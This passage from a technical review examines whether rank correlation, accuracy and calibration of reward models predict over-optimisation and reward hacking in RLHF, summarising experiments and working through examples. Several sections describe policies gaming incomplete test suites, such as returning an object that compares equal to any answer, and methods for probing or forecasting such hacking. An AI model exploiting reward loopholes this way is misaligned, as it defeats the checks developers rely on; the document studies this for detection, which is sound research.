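Another experiment shows why agreement at the start of training can mislead. Ye and Benton took the fine-tuned proxies from successive rounds and used each to train a new policy from scratch. The proxies agreed with the expert about equally on responses close to the original policy's, but after several hundred steps, those from later rounds agreed with the expert more. The second- and third-round proxies recovered the full gain, while the first-round proxy did not. The first-round proxy had learned only from the original policy's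 responses, so its weakness appeared only after the new policy's responses had begun to differ from those.

If stale training data is the problem, one possible remedy is to choose new examples carefully. Ye and Benton compared two targeted ways of choosing examples for rubrics and prompts with random choice, using a pool of about 100 responses. One selected responses by how much the proxy's repeated grades varied, and the other by how far the proxy's advantages differed from the expert's. Neither produced better agreement than random choice, and two prompts written from the same examples differed by more than the selection methods did. These results are only weak evidence against the conflict-based selection in the previous section, which compares the reward with the policy's likelihoods and collects far more labels.

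All these results come from one or two runs per method. Even runs with identical data could over-optimise at quite different points, so the size and timing of the falls are uncertain.

### Is the warning early enough to be worth its cost?

In theory, agreement should fall before the gold reward does. According to the derivation, agreement determines how fast the gold reward rises, so it should reach zero just as the gold reward peaks. The curve that Gao and colleagues fitted to best-of-N sampling suggests how much earlier agreement might start to fall. On that curve, the gold reward is d(α − βd) and its slope is α − 2βd, which declines steadily from the start. Halfway to the peak, the slope has fallen by half, although the gold reward is still rising.

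In practice, agreement can still be positive after the gold reward has begun to fall, so an alarm set at zero may come too late. A higher threshold might work, but the right level probably varies between proxies. Ye and Benton do not report a lead time, and in their most detailed example agreement and gold reward declined together. They also do not suggest a threshold, and they recommend the correlation as an aid to understanding training runs.

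Measuring the correlation also requires many expert scores, about 1,000 for a clean measurement. To decide when to stop training, Ye and Benton instead checked the gold reward directly, using 100 expert scores every 50 steps, or 1,000 over 500 steps. Measuring the correlation at each check would take about 10,000, a tenth of the number needed to train on expert scores from start to finish.

Using fewer responses would make the correlation too noisy. With 100 responses, in about six groups of 16, the difference between two measurements would have a standard error of about 0.15, so a fall from 0.3 to 0.1 could easily be chance. The average gold reward is less noisy. If scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, the mean of 100 has a standard error of about one point, compared with the 39-point gain at stake in the creative writing task.

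Anyone who has paid for 1,000 expert scores can also average them, which measures the gold reward more precisely than a smaller sample would. The correlation is therefore worth computing as an alarm only if it reveals a problem sooner than the average of the same scores. One could test this by computing both at every checkpoint, setting the two alarms to the same false-alarm rate, and seeing which goes off first. The same data would show whether Kendall's tau does better or worse than the Pearson correlation.

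The case for measuring agreement before training is stronger. One set of expert scores is enough to compare any number of proxies, since each new proxy requires collecting only its own grades. Ye and Benton compared 20 candidate prompts for Qwen on 800 expert-scored responses and combined the best three.

### Testing whether the policy knows how to cheat

A correlation can detect only the cheating that appears in the policy's current responses. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, looked for an earlier sign by asking the policy about cheating it may not have done. They trained several language models on programming problems and used a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Coder for the most detailed experiments. The proxy reward came from an incomplete set of tests with three known loopholes, one of which let the model return an object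 that compares as equal to any expected answer. The gold reward came from a complete set of tests.

At each checkpoint, Beigi and colleagues showed the policy a fixed set of solutions that passed the proxy tests but failed the complete ones. They asked the policy whether each solution was correct, whether the tests would accept it, and what would explain the result. Two other language models graded the replies from 0 to 5. The probe score was the share of solutions for which the policy scored at least 4 on all three questions.

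The probe score passed 0.35 near step 124, about 40 steps before sustained hacking began near step 164. Sustained hacking here means hacking in at least 25% of responses in two consecutive evaluations. The 0.35 threshold was chosen after the fact for description, but Beigi and colleagues report the same order of events for nearby thresholds.

The probe also provided information that the current hack rate did not. Among checkpoints where fewer than 5% of responses were hacks, the average hack rate twenty steps later was 5% for those with a low probe score and 37% for those with a high score.

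But the lead is smaller when measured against answer quality. The gold reward, which is the share of solutions passing the complete tests, peaked at 49% near step 100 and then fell to 12%. The probe score crossed its threshold about 24 steps after that peak. Two of its components passed a lower threshold sooner. The policy's ability to judge correctness passed it near step 27 and its ability to predict test results near step 47, but both abilities could also improve in a sound training run. The component most specific to cheating, the ability to explain how to exploit the tests, passed the same threshold near step 103.

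The probe measures the policy's ability to hack rather than its current behavior. When Beigi and colleagues switched a hacking model to the gold reward, its hack rate fell from 40% to 3%, but the probe score stayed at about 0.73. That score would be a false alarm while the gold reward stayed in place. But when they restored the faulty tests, sustained hacking returned in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time.

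The method needs no new gold labels during training because the collection of solutions stays the same, but it does need examples of the relevant hacks in advance and a policy that can discuss them. Beigi and colleagues compared their score with the current hack rate, not with a rank correlation between proxy and gold rewards.

### Predicting hacking before training

Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, try to predict when hacking will take over before training begins. Their simulator, also called SimHack, doesn't model the network itself. For each programming problem, it keeps only the probabilities that the policy will answer correctly, hack or do something else. It then repeats two steps:

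1. Draw a batch of simulated answers from these probabilities.
2. Adjust the probabilities for all problems according to which answers the reward favored, including the effect that success on one problem has on others.

The simulator learns the size of these adjustments from a few real training runs. It can then simulate a new training plan many times with little compute, using only some answers from the untrained policy.

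In the main test, the researchers fitted the simulator to 10 runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model and predicted the results of eight new training plans for a 4-billion-parameter model. They defined onset as the first step at which at least half the responses were hacks. The predicted median onset was off by 11.3% on average. Estimating it from five real runs of the same plan was off by 23.5%, because onset varies so much from run to run. SimHack also ranked the eight plans by onset with a Spearman correlation of 0.85, compared with 0.67 for the five real runs. This correlation is calculated across training plans rather than responses, so it doesn't measure reward-gold agreement.

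Deng and colleagues used these forecasts to choose four orders in which to present the problems. In real training, the onset of hacking came 96.6% later on average with these orders than with four standard ones, and the models solved slightly more problems without hacking before onset. Starting with easy problems, a common practice, led to earlier onset than many of the alternatives. The initial hack rate alone was a poor predictor of onset, since some policies that hacked more at the start took longer to reach it.

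SimHack gives the longest possible lead, but it can forecast only hacks that a detector can recognise and that occur in its reference runs. It also requires the new plan to use problems from the same pool. Collecting the full dataset of 325 runs took about 9,000 GPU hours, although each forecast used only a small part of it.

The paper does not test reward-gold correlation as a predictor, but waiting for a negative correlation would not detect hacking under its main reward. A solution earned full marks if it either passed the real tests or exploited the loophole, so correct solutions always had the highest possible reward. The correlation between correctness and reward therefore cannot be negative, whatever the share of hacks.

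In a simplified pass/fail version where 40% of responses are correct, 10% are hacks and 50% fail, the correlation between proxy and gold is 0.82. (Pearson's correlation, Spearman's rho and tau-b are equal for two pass/fail scores.) If training then changes these shares to 20%, 50% and 30%, the correlation falls to 0.33. It is still positive, although half the responses are hacks and the share of correct ones has halved. The correlation also gives little warning while hacks are rare. With 40% correct and 1% hacks, it is 0.98.

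### Stress tests and prompt-level forecasts

Researchers can also test the proxy itself. An evaluator stress test changes something about a response that should not matter, such as its formatting, and compares the effect on the score with the effect of a real change in content. If adding bullet points raises the score more than correcting a factual error does, a policy will probably learn to add bullet points. Researchers can run these tests before training and repeat them on the policy's new responses, without ranking anything. The main weakness is that someone has to think of the right change. The high correlation between reward and length in *ODIN* was a similar clue, found by looking for a particular bias.

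Forecasts for individual prompts are harder. Abahana (2026), in *When RLHF Fails*, trained models about the size of GPT-2 and compared their responses to 64 prompts at successive checkpoints. A prompt counted as hacked if its proxy reward rose from one checkpoint to the next while its score from a language model judge fell. A simple statistical model predicted these cases with an AUC of 0.82, using only measurements from the earlier checkpoint. But hacked cases made up only 6.6% of the test data, and although the statistical model identified 79% of them, five out of six of the cases it flagged were false positives.

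Even this result may be due in large part to chance. The strongest predictor was a high judge score at the earlier checkpoint, and a low proxy reward also raised the predicted risk. Noise alone would produce both patterns, because unusually high or low scores tend to be followed by more typical ones. The same prompts also appeared in the training and test data, which may have made prediction easier.

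Abahana did not compute a rank correlation, but one can be calculated from the published counts. The earlier and later responses to a prompt form a pair, which is concordant if the proxy and the judge both rose or both fell. Excluding pairs where either score stayed the same, 199 were concordant and 249 were discordant. Tau is −0.11, and the proxy agreed with the judge on only 44% of pairs, slightly worse than guessing. With so little agreement, the experiment provides little evidence about whether a warning would come in time when a reward starts out sound and fails later.

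## Does rank correlation predict results better than accuracy or calibration?

Tracking agreement during a training run shows how reliable one reward remains. To test a statistic across many reward models, researchers compute it for each one, optimise a policy against each, and check whether the models that score well produce better policies. In these tests, Kendall's tau has predicted results about as well as pairwise accuracy, and calibration error has predicted them poorly. The choice of what to rank mattered more than the choice of statistic.

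### What calibration measures

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a response that leads by g points has a predicted chance σ(g) of winning. The reward model is calibrated if these predictions match the actual win rates, so that responses with a predicted 70% chance win 70% of their comparisons.

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the mismatch. One sorts the pairs into bins by predicted probability and computes

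ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

n_b is the number of pairs in bin b, and n is the total number of pairs. Accuracy_b is the share of the bin's pairs that the reward model orders correctly, and confidence_b is the average probability the model gives to the response it favors.

Suppose there are 100 pairs. On 60 of them, the reward model scores its favored response about 0.4 points higher, which corresponds to a predicted 60% chance of being right. On the other 40, the lead is 2.2 points, which corresponds to a 90% chance. If the model is right on 33 of the 60 (55%) and 30 of the 40 (75%), it is overconfident in both bins, and its ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.09.

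A reward model can be calibrated and still rank badly. If its score gaps are always 0.1, it gives the higher-scored response in every pair a 52.5% chance of being preferred. If it is right on 52.5% of pairs, its ECE is zero but its tau is only 0.05. Conversely, a reward model that orders every pair correctly with gaps of 0.4 has a tau of 1 but an ECE of 0.40, because it predicts 60% and is right every time. Multiplying all its scores by ten would cut the ECE to 0.02 without changing the ranking.

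Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026) prove in *Calibrated Preference Learning* that good calibration on pairs doesn't guarantee good calibration on longer rankings either. In one of their examples, three items are equally likely to fall in any of the six possible orders. A model gives the orders ABC and CBA a probability of 1/3 each, and the other four 1/12 each. Its pairwise predictions are all 50%, which is correct, but it gives B only a 1/6 chance of coming first, when the true chance is 1/3. This matters for best-of-N, which depends on which response comes first.

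### Ten reward models that take turns as gold

The most direct comparison of these statistics is in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024). They trained ten reward models from Llama 3 8B Instruct on the same set of about 105,000 preference pairs, flipping a different share of the labels for each model. They then used each model in turn as the gold reward and the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 combinations.

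Llama 3 8B Instruct was also the starting policy. Wen and colleagues optimised it against each reward model in two ways, by best-of-N with N = 1,280 and by PPO with no KL penalty. They measured the result as

(gold reward after optimising the proxy − gold reward at the start) / (gold reward after optimising the gold − gold reward at the start)

A value of 1 means that optimising the proxy worked as well as optimising the gold reward, and a negative value means that optimising the proxy made the policy worse. The paper calls this a measure of policy regret, the loss from optimising the wrong reward, but higher values mean less regret. A positive correlation between accuracy and this measure therefore means that more accurate proxies tended to give better policies.

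The test prompts came from RewardBench, a widely used collection of prompts with one good and one bad response each. On its 2,733 distinct prompts, a proxy's accuracy had a Spearman correlation of 0.75 with the result under best-of-N and 0.61 under PPO. Choosing the most accurate of the nine proxies helped but was far from reliable. The resulting policy's average 1/rank was 0.63 under best-of-N and 0.52 under PPO. Always finding the best policy would give 1, and choosing at random would give 0.31.

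Wen and colleagues then sampled five responses per prompt and compared several statistics. The table shows the Spearman correlation of each with the result.

| Statistic | Best-of-N | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Kendall's tau | 0.665 | 0.686 |
| Spearman's rho | 0.664 | 0.680 |
| Pearson correlation | 0.663 | 0.685 |
| Pairwise accuracy | 0.656 | 0.671 |
| Best-of-five | 0.666 | 0.670 |
| Chatterjee's ξ | 0.677 | 0.688 |
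| ECE | 0.173 | 0.063 |
| Accuracy with only two responses per prompt | 0.635 | 0.642 |

Best-of-five is the gain in gold reward from keeping the proxy's favorite of the five responses, as a share of the largest possible gain.

Tau's slight lead over accuracy can't be a real advantage. Without ties, the two carry the same information, and every prompt has the same number of pairs, so they must rank the proxies in the same order. The gaps of 0.009 and 0.015 must come from ties or some detail of the computation, and both are within the stated uncertainty of about 0.02.

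The uncertainty from training is probably larger still. In a separate experiment on KL penalties, Wen and colleagues again ran PPO on the same reward models with no penalty, and the correlation between accuracy and result was 0.48 instead of 0.61. It was 0.67 with a penalty of 0.05 and 0.63 with a penalty of 0.1. Variation this large makes the top six rows of the table indistinguishable.

Chatterjee's ξ has the highest values but would be a poor choice for detecting misspecification because it cannot distinguish a perfect ranking from a reversed one. It is calculated from the sum of the jumps in proxy rank between consecutive responses, listed in gold order. With five responses, both rankings have four jumps of one place, so both get the maximum ξ of 0.5. ξ presumably did well here because few of the proxies ranked responses in reverse.

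Accuracy, tau, rho and the Pearson correlation also stay the same when the gold and proxy rewards are swapped, but the results of optimisation do not. Training on reward model A and judging by B can turn out well even when training on B and judging by A turns out badly. So none of these four statistics could predict every result, even if measured perfectly.

ECE did poorly because it depends on the scale of the scores, and scale made no difference to what these experiments optimised. Doubling every score doesn't change which response best-of-N selects or, without a KL penalty, which policy is optimal. An overconfident proxy and an underconfident one with the same ranking would have very different ECEs but should produce equally good policies.

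### Which responses and prompts to test on

The choice of test pairs affected the correlations more than the choice of ranking statistic. To study this, Wen and colleagues sorted many responses to each prompt by gold reward and divided them into ranges. They built test sets in which the better response of each pair came from one range and the worse response from another.

For best-of-N, accuracy predicted results best when measured on pairs with the better response from the middle of the ranking and the worse one from lower down. For PPO, it predicted results best on pairs with one response from near the top and one from the middle. This is probably because PPO optimises harder. Best-of-N with N = 1,280 can move the policy by a KL divergence of at most about 6.2, whereas PPO without a penalty has no fixed limit. PPO's responses end up higher in the gold ranking, so the proxy's mistakes among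 good responses matter more. A test set full of obviously bad responses would therefore give little information about a reward model intended for PPO.

Taking the test responses from the policy's own starting model made no consistent difference. Of the four language models tried as sources, the policy's own gave the highest correlation for PPO (0.65) but the lowest for best-of-N (0.64), and most of the differences were small. These responses came from the policy before optimisation, so the results don't show whether responses from a partly trained policy would be more informative, as Ye and Benton's experiments suggest.

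Under best-of-N, accuracy on mathematics prompts predicted results on mathematics better than accuracy on other subjects did. Its correlation with those results was 0.61, compared with 0.24 to 0.34 for accuracy on the other four categories. Under PPO, the correlation between accuracy on mathematics and results on mathematics was only 0.15. PPO trains one policy on all the prompts together, so learning from one category can affect the others.

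More responses per prompt also helped, as the last row of the table shows. With the total number of responses fixed, adding responses per prompt was usually better than adding prompts, though the benefit shrank as the test set grew. Wen and colleagues also simulated error-prone labellers making a fixed number of pairwise comparisons. Extra responses per prompt still helped predict best-of-N results, with quickly diminishing returns, but did not significantly improve predictions of PPO results.

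### Equal accuracy, different over-optimisation

If a proxy's only fault were independent, normally distributed noise, the gold reward would never fall, as the first section noted, and accuracy or tau would determine how much gold reward each point of proxy reward brings. Wen and colleagues worked out this relation numerically, but it also has a simple closed form. Let ρ be the Pearson correlation between proxy and gold scores. For normal distributions, tau = (2/π) arcsin ρ, and each extra point of proxy reward brings ρ² points of gold reward on average. Therefore

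gold gained per point of proxy = sin²(π × tau / 2)

A tau of 0.3 gives 0.21, a tau of 0.5 gives 0.5 and a tau of 0.7 gives 0.79.

The experiments did not follow the formula closely. Best-of-N produced almost no decline in gold reward when the gold model was the reward model trained on unflipped labels. When the gold model was instead the one trained with 15% of its labels flipped, gold reward fell noticeably with nearly all the proxies, including some about as accurate as those in the first case. Accuracy was therefore not enough to tell whether a proxy would slow improvement or reverse it, and tau would have been no better.

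The ten reward models are also more alike than those a developer would normally choose between. They share a base model and training data and differ only in how many labels were randomly flipped, so they probably lack the distinct systematic biases of separately built reward models. In another test, Wen and colleagues found that accuracy predicted best-of-N results much less well when they varied the amount of training data than when they varied the base model.

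### Nine reward models and 12,190 human votes

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, used real people as the gold standard. They chose nine popular, high-scoring reward models and used each to train a separate copy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct:

1. They sampled 16 responses from Llama to each of 8,000 prompts.
2. The reward model scored all 16. The top-scoring response became the preferred one, and a response at a randomly drawn rank became the rejected one. The drawn ranks were the same for all nine reward models.
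3. They trained Llama on these pairs with DPO.

Visitors to Chatbot Arena then compared anonymous answers from the nine trained models and three unmodified Llama models, two at a time, and cast 12,190 votes in six days. The trained models' scores ranged from 1172 to 1216, each with a margin of error of about 10 points. With that 44-point gap, the best model would beat the worst about 56% of the time. Four trained models scored slightly below the untrained model's 1178, though within the margin of error.

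Frick and colleagues tested which statistics predicted these scores by computing several on a separate set of 16,038 human votes comparing responses from 20 well-known language models. Accuracy, the share of votes the reward model agreed with, predicted the scores best. Kendall's tau and Spearman's rho had almost no correlation with the scores. The older RewardBench score, which many developers used to choose reward models, had a negative correlation.

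They also tested the reward models on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code, with 32 responses to each. Accuracy again predicted results well, as did AUC, and mathematics was the most predictive subject. But accuracy on human votes predicted results better than any of these measures of correctness, perhaps because visitors to Chatbot Arena consider more than correctness when they vote.

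A reward model's scores in its weakest categories predicted results better than its average score. Frick and colleagues divided the votes into categories such as hard prompts, coding and mathematics, and put the scores in each category on a common scale. They summarised each reward model by a low quantile of its category scores, close to its worst, instead of the mean. This raised the correlation with the human results for nearly every statistic, and the correlation for accuracy reached 0.80. Their explanation is that a policy can exploit weakness in any one area during training, even if the reward model is good elsewhere.

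The sample is small for such conclusions. With nine reward models, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.3 to 0.96 for a correlation of 0.80, and −0.66 to 0.66 for a correlation of zero. The 0.80 is also the highest value over many possible quantiles, and selecting the highest value tends to overstate the correlation. DPO trains on a fixed set of responses, so the experiment also provides little evidence about methods in which the policy keeps producing new responses and may over-optimise.

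### Ranking responses or ranking language models

Wen and colleagues found tau to be among the better predictors, while Frick and colleagues found it nearly useless, but the two teams ranked different things. Wen's team computed tau over the responses to each prompt, then averaged across prompts. Frick's team used each reward model to rank the 20 language models, then computed a single tau between that ranking and the human one.

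Athene-RM-70B agreed with 66.6% of the human votes, which corresponds to a tau of 0.33 on individual pairs of responses, but its tau on the ranking of the 20 language models was 0.82. A reward model can be wrong about many individual responses and still be right about which language model is better on average, because errors in both directions cancel over hundreds of comparisons.

A tau over 20 language models is also coarse, because it is based on only 190 pairs of models. The difference between Athene-RM-70B's 0.82 and the 0.78 of its smaller version, Athene-RM-8B, comes from four pairs. The better judge by tau can also be the worse one by agreement with votes. With one set of instructions, Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with 65.7% of votes, slightly fewer than Athene-RM-70B, but ranked the language models better, with a tau of 0.91.

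In an extreme case, a reward could score each response with the average human rating of the language model that wrote it, regardless of what the response says. This reward would rank the 20 models perfectly. But in training, all the responses come from the same policy, so they would all get the same score and the policy would learn nothing.

*Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) points out that machine translation researchers have long separated segment-level tests from system-level tests. A segment-level test checks whether a metric orders individual outputs correctly, and a system-level test checks whether it does so for whole systems. Results on one may not carry over to the other, so the test should match the intended use. Training on preferences between responses calls for a segment-level test.

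On this reading, the two experiments largely agree. Frick and colleagues found that accuracy was the best predictor, but the votes they used mostly supply one pair per prompt, which makes accuracy equivalent to the within-prompt tau that worked for Wen and colleagues. The results from Frick and colleagues are evidence against testing a reward by how well it ranks language models, but not against Kendall's tau.

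### Does accuracy still predict results?

In later work, accuracy predicted best-of-N results well but reinforcement learning results less well. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor to RewardBench, with 1,865 prompts, mostly unpublished questions from real users. For most prompts, the reward model must pick the one correct response out of four, so guessing scores 25%. Across 113 reward models, the benchmark score had a Pearson correlation of 0.87 with performance on seven other tests, where each reward model chose the best of 16 responses. This is much firmer evidence than a correlation from nine or ten reward models, although some of the 113 were closely related versions of one another.

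The results for PPO were different. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train Tulu 3 8B SFT, an openly available language model, and measured each resulting policy's average score on nine tests. Reward models with low benchmark scores produced worse policies, but between benchmark scores of about 50 and 69, higher accuracy improved the policy little or not at all. Policies in that range scored close to the 60.3 that DPO achieved from a starting score of 54.1.

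Some accurate reward models performed much worse when they came from a different line of models than the policy, or had learned from different kinds of prompts than those used in PPO. Other benchmarks also failed to predict these drops. Malik and colleagues conclude that good accuracy is necessary but not sufficient. They advise developers to apply a high-scoring reward model's training recipe to a model from their own policy's line, rather than use the reward model itself.

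A newer kind of reward model writes out its reasons before choosing between two responses. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that accuracy can miss serious faults in these models. They compared two of them, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, whose accuracies differed by no more than 0.6 percentage points on each of three benchmarks. They then trained a policy with each. The training reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy trained with RRM-32B collapsed, while the one trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving.

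The reward models differed in the reasons for their choices. Lai and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro compare each model's explanations with reference explanations to find cases where the model chose correctly for a bad reason, such as preferring a sympathetic reply only because it used bullet points. On the HelpSteer3 benchmark, 59% of RRM-32B's correct choices were made for bad reasons, compared with 40% of Qwen3-14B's. They then defined a fidelity score, the share of pairs on which both the choice and the reason were right, and correlated it with the quality of the trained policies.

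In the reported correlations, fidelity predicts results much better than accuracy does, but much of the gap comes from RRM-32B. Readers can recalculate the correlations without it from the published scores for the other six reward models.

| Benchmark | Accuracy, all seven | Accuracy, without RRM-32B | Fidelity, all seven | Fidelity, without RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 0.37 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
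| RewardBench 2 | 0.38 | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| Frick and colleagues' human votes | 0.22 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.92 |

Among the remaining six, accuracy predicted results fairly well and fidelity somewhat better, though six is too few to be sure of the difference. RRM-32B still matters because it is the kind of faulty reward that a diagnostic should catch. A tau on the same pairs would also have missed it. Checking reasons requires reference explanations and a strong model to compare them, and it can't be done for ordinary reward models, which output only a number.

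More recently, Thies and colleagues measured the calibration of reward models on RewardBench 2, using the probability that each model's scores imply for the best of four responses. Well-calibrated models tended to be accurate. The relationship was strongest for safety and staying on topic, and weakest for mathematics and following precise instructions, where a small error can make a whole response wrong.

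This doesn't contradict the low correlations for ECE in Wen's experiment, which compared ECE with the performance of trained policies rather than with accuracy. The link between ECE and accuracy may also partly follow from how ECE is calculated. If most reward models are about 90% confident, one that is right 85% of the time will have a much lower ECE than one that is right 50% of the time. Thies and colleagues leave the effect of calibration on training to future work.

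### When the size of a score matters

Rank statistics and best-of-N both ignore the size of the gaps between scores. Other uses of a reward depend on those gaps, so calibration can matter for them even when the ranking is perfect. The evidence for this is mostly arithmetic, since none of the experiments above tested it directly.

The scale of the reward matters in ordinary reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, because the optimal policy depends on the reward divided by the penalty coefficient β. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving β, so an overconfident reward model pushes the policy further from the reference policy than the developer intended. Wen and colleagues set the penalty to zero in their main experiments, which removed this effect.

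Rank correlation can also miss calibration errors that matter when rewards are added together. Suppose response A leads B by 1.0 on helpfulness, while B leads A by 0.6 on safety. If both reward models are calibrated, the sum favors A by 0.4. If the safety model is overconfident and its scores are twice as large as they should be, B leads by 1.2 on safety and the sum favors B by 0.2. Tau would still be 1 for both models, because each ranks the responses correctly on its own subject.

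Thresholds raise a similar problem. A developer might have a human review any response that the reward model gives less than a 90% chance of beating a standard answer. If the reward model is overconfident, too many responses will skip review, even though their ranking is unchanged.

Average reward depends on the gaps between rewards as well as their order. Muslimani and colleagues give an example from self-driving cars, with a reward of 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. This order matches what people would choose. A driver who completes the trip safely 90% of the time and crashes 10% of the time gets an average reward of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, which is higher than the reward for staying parked, but most people would rather stay parked. Adding this driver as a fourth option makes one of the six pairs discordant and lowers tau from 1 to 0.67. Asking people to rank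 gambles as well as certain outcomes is therefore one way to detect errors in the size of a reward with a rank statistic.

Equally good answers pose a related problem, which Malik and colleagues test with questions such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A reward model should score every correct answer above every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong should be larger than the spread among the right answers. If "red" scores 3, "green" 1 and "brown" 0.5, the order is correct, but switching from green to red gains four times as much reward as switching from brown to green. A policy trained on these scores would learn mainly to say "red".

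When a reward model is overconfident by the same factor everywhere, dividing all its scores by a constant chosen on held-out comparisons fixes the problem without changing the ranking. Gao and colleagues rescaled their proxies similarly. This rescaling can't fix a wrong ranking. It also can't fix a reward model that is overconfident on one subject and underconfident on another, so ECE is worth checking separately by category.

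### Choosing a reward before training

In much of reinforcement learning outside language models, people write the reward function by hand. Muslimani and colleagues tested whether a rank correlation helps people choose a good one. Their Trajectory Alignment Coefficient is the tau-b between a person's ranking of several trajectories (complete records of an agent's behavior) and the ranking of the same trajectories by total reward.

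The trajectories should begin from the same starting state, just as responses should be compared on the same prompt. Designers often speed up learning by adding a bonus of γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to each step from state s to state s′, where Φ is any function of the state and γ is the discount on future rewards. Over a long trajectory, the bonuses cancel except for −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state s₀. If all trajectories start in the same state, their returns shift by the same amount and tau-b is unchanged. The bonus can reverse the order of trajectories that start in different states, even though it doesn't change the best policy.

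Eleven people with experience in reinforcement learning took part in the user study. The task was a simple game in which an agent searches a 4 × 4 grid for food and water. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and it aims to spend as little time hungry as possible. Participants saw an expert's ranking of 12 trajectories and then chose between pairs of reward functions, four times in each of three conditions. Muslimani and colleagues counted a choice as successful if agents trained on the chosen reward did better than those trained on the alternative.

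| Information shown | Successful choices | Workload (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward functions only | 65% | 3.19 |
| Reward functions and coefficient | 93% | 1.96 |
| Reward functions, coefficient and a plot of both rankings | 95% | 1.83 |

The improvements in success and workload were statistically significant. With only the reward functions, 55% of participants did no better than chance. Participants also took 40% to 50% less time on average when they had the coefficient, but this difference was not significant, and it doesn't include the time an expert would need to rank the trajectories. Most participants (73%) liked the version with the plot best, and some found the coefficient alone too condensed to be useful.

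The choices were easier than many real ones. In 11 of the 12 pairs of reward functions, the worse reward produced agents that almost never satisfied their hunger. Their average final scores were below 2 out of 200, compared with about 30 to 52 for agents trained with the better reward. The expert's ranking also came from the same measure that decided which reward was better, so it contained no human error. The study shows that people can use tau-b to avoid a very bad reward, but not that it would help them choose between two reasonable ones.

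Twelve trajectories may be too few for that. Muslimani and colleagues computed the coefficient for 54 reward functions, first from 12 trajectories and then from 1,200. The two sets of coefficients ranked the reward functions similarly, with an average tau of 0.83 and a standard deviation of 0.11 across samples. The average rose to 0.93 with 25 trajectories and 0.98 with 100.

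## How can a high correlation hide a damaging error?

Suppose a reward model ranks 100 responses to a prompt perfectly, except that it puts the worst one first. That response forms a discordant pair with each of the other 99, and the remaining 4,851 pairs are concordant, so tau is 0.96. Spearman's rho is 0.94. Yet best-of-100 returns the worst response. If the reward model had instead put the best response last, tau would also be 0.96, but best-of-100 would return the second-best response. Tau gives every discordant pair the same weight, while best-of-N depends almost entirely on the top of the ranking.

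As with the five stories earlier, tau also doesn't depend on how bad the misplaced response is. Suppose the proxy scores run from 1 to 100 and match the gold rewards of the other 99 responses. Tau is 0.96 whether the misplaced response has a gold reward of 0 or −1,000, but the Pearson correlation is 0.94 in the first case and only 0.09 in the second.

### How optimisation finds the error

The harm from an error at the top depends on how strongly one optimises. Suppose the policy can write an unlimited variety of responses to a prompt, and the proxy scores the worst 1% above all the others but otherwise gets the order right. Tau on the policy's ordinary responses is again 0.96. Best-of-N picks a bad response whenever the N samples include at least one, which happens with probability 1 − 0.99^N.

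| N | Chance of picking a bad response | Average gold percentile of the pick | Tau among the picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 50 | 0.96 |
| 4 | 4% | 77 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 10% | 82 | 0.65 |
| 16 | 15% | 80 | 0.49 |
| 64 | 47% | 52 | 0.00 |
| 256 | 92% | 8 | 0.72 |

To compute the last column, one would repeat best-of-N many times and compare the proxy and gold rankings of the chosen responses. The gold reward rises until about N = 10 and then collapses because of an error in 1% of responses. Tau measured at the start would be 0.96, which is too high to suggest that this would happen.

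A fresh tau does better, but it is still 0.65 when the gold reward peaks. At N = 256 it is back up to 0.72, because nearly all the picks are now bad and the proxy ranks the bad ones correctly against each other. A recovery in tau late in training could therefore mean that the policy now makes the error consistently.

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty has the same effect, because the optimal policy multiplies each response's reference probability by a factor that grows exponentially with reward. Suppose 1 in 10,000 of the reference policy's responses to a prompt have a flaw that raises their reward by five points, and the rest all have equal rewards. The optimal policy produces flawed responses 1.5% of the time at β = 1 and 69% of the time at β = 0.5. A sample of 1,000 responses from the reference policy has a 90% chance of containing no flawed responses, so the original tau would almost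 certainly not reflect the flaw.

This change in what the policy writes is called distribution shift. It makes an old measurement of agreement out of date even if the reward model and the judges stay the same, and it probably explains much of the fall in agreement that Ye and Benton measured during training.

### A rare category of prompts

Averaging over prompts can hide a different kind of error. If a reward model has a tau of 0.8 on 95% of prompts and −1 on the other 5%, its average tau is 0.71. A reward model with a tau of 0.71 on every prompt would have the same average, but the first one ranks the worst available response highest on one prompt in 20.

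Smaller categories are harder to notice. If only 1% of prompts are reversed, the average falls from 0.80 to 0.78. Even with 1,000 prompts and eight responses to each, a fall that small could easily be chance. The individual taus are more informative. A random ranking of eight responses has a 1 in 40,320 chance of being a perfect reversal, so ten prompts with a tau of −1 would be obvious. A category with a true tau of −0.2 would be easy to miss unless someone already suspected it and averaged those prompts separately.

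The developer or the users choose the prompts, so optimisation does not make these prompts more common. The harm may stay within the category, although a habit learned there can spread to other prompts. Even harm limited to the 5% may be serious if those prompts are questions about drug doses. Frick and colleagues found that a reward model's performance in its weakest categories predicted results better than its average performance, which fits this pattern.

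### What can a correlation guarantee?

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) builds its definition of reward hacking around this problem. A reward is a correlated proxy if its Pearson correlation r with the true reward is above zero on the behavior of a base policy, such as the reference policy. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for that proxy earns less true reward than the base policy did. The definition excludes rewards that were never sensible, such as the true reward with its sign flipped. It also allows the proxy to be wrong by any amount about behavior the base policy never produces.

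Their main theorem limits the damage. With both gains measured in standard deviations under the base policy,

gold gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) χ²)]
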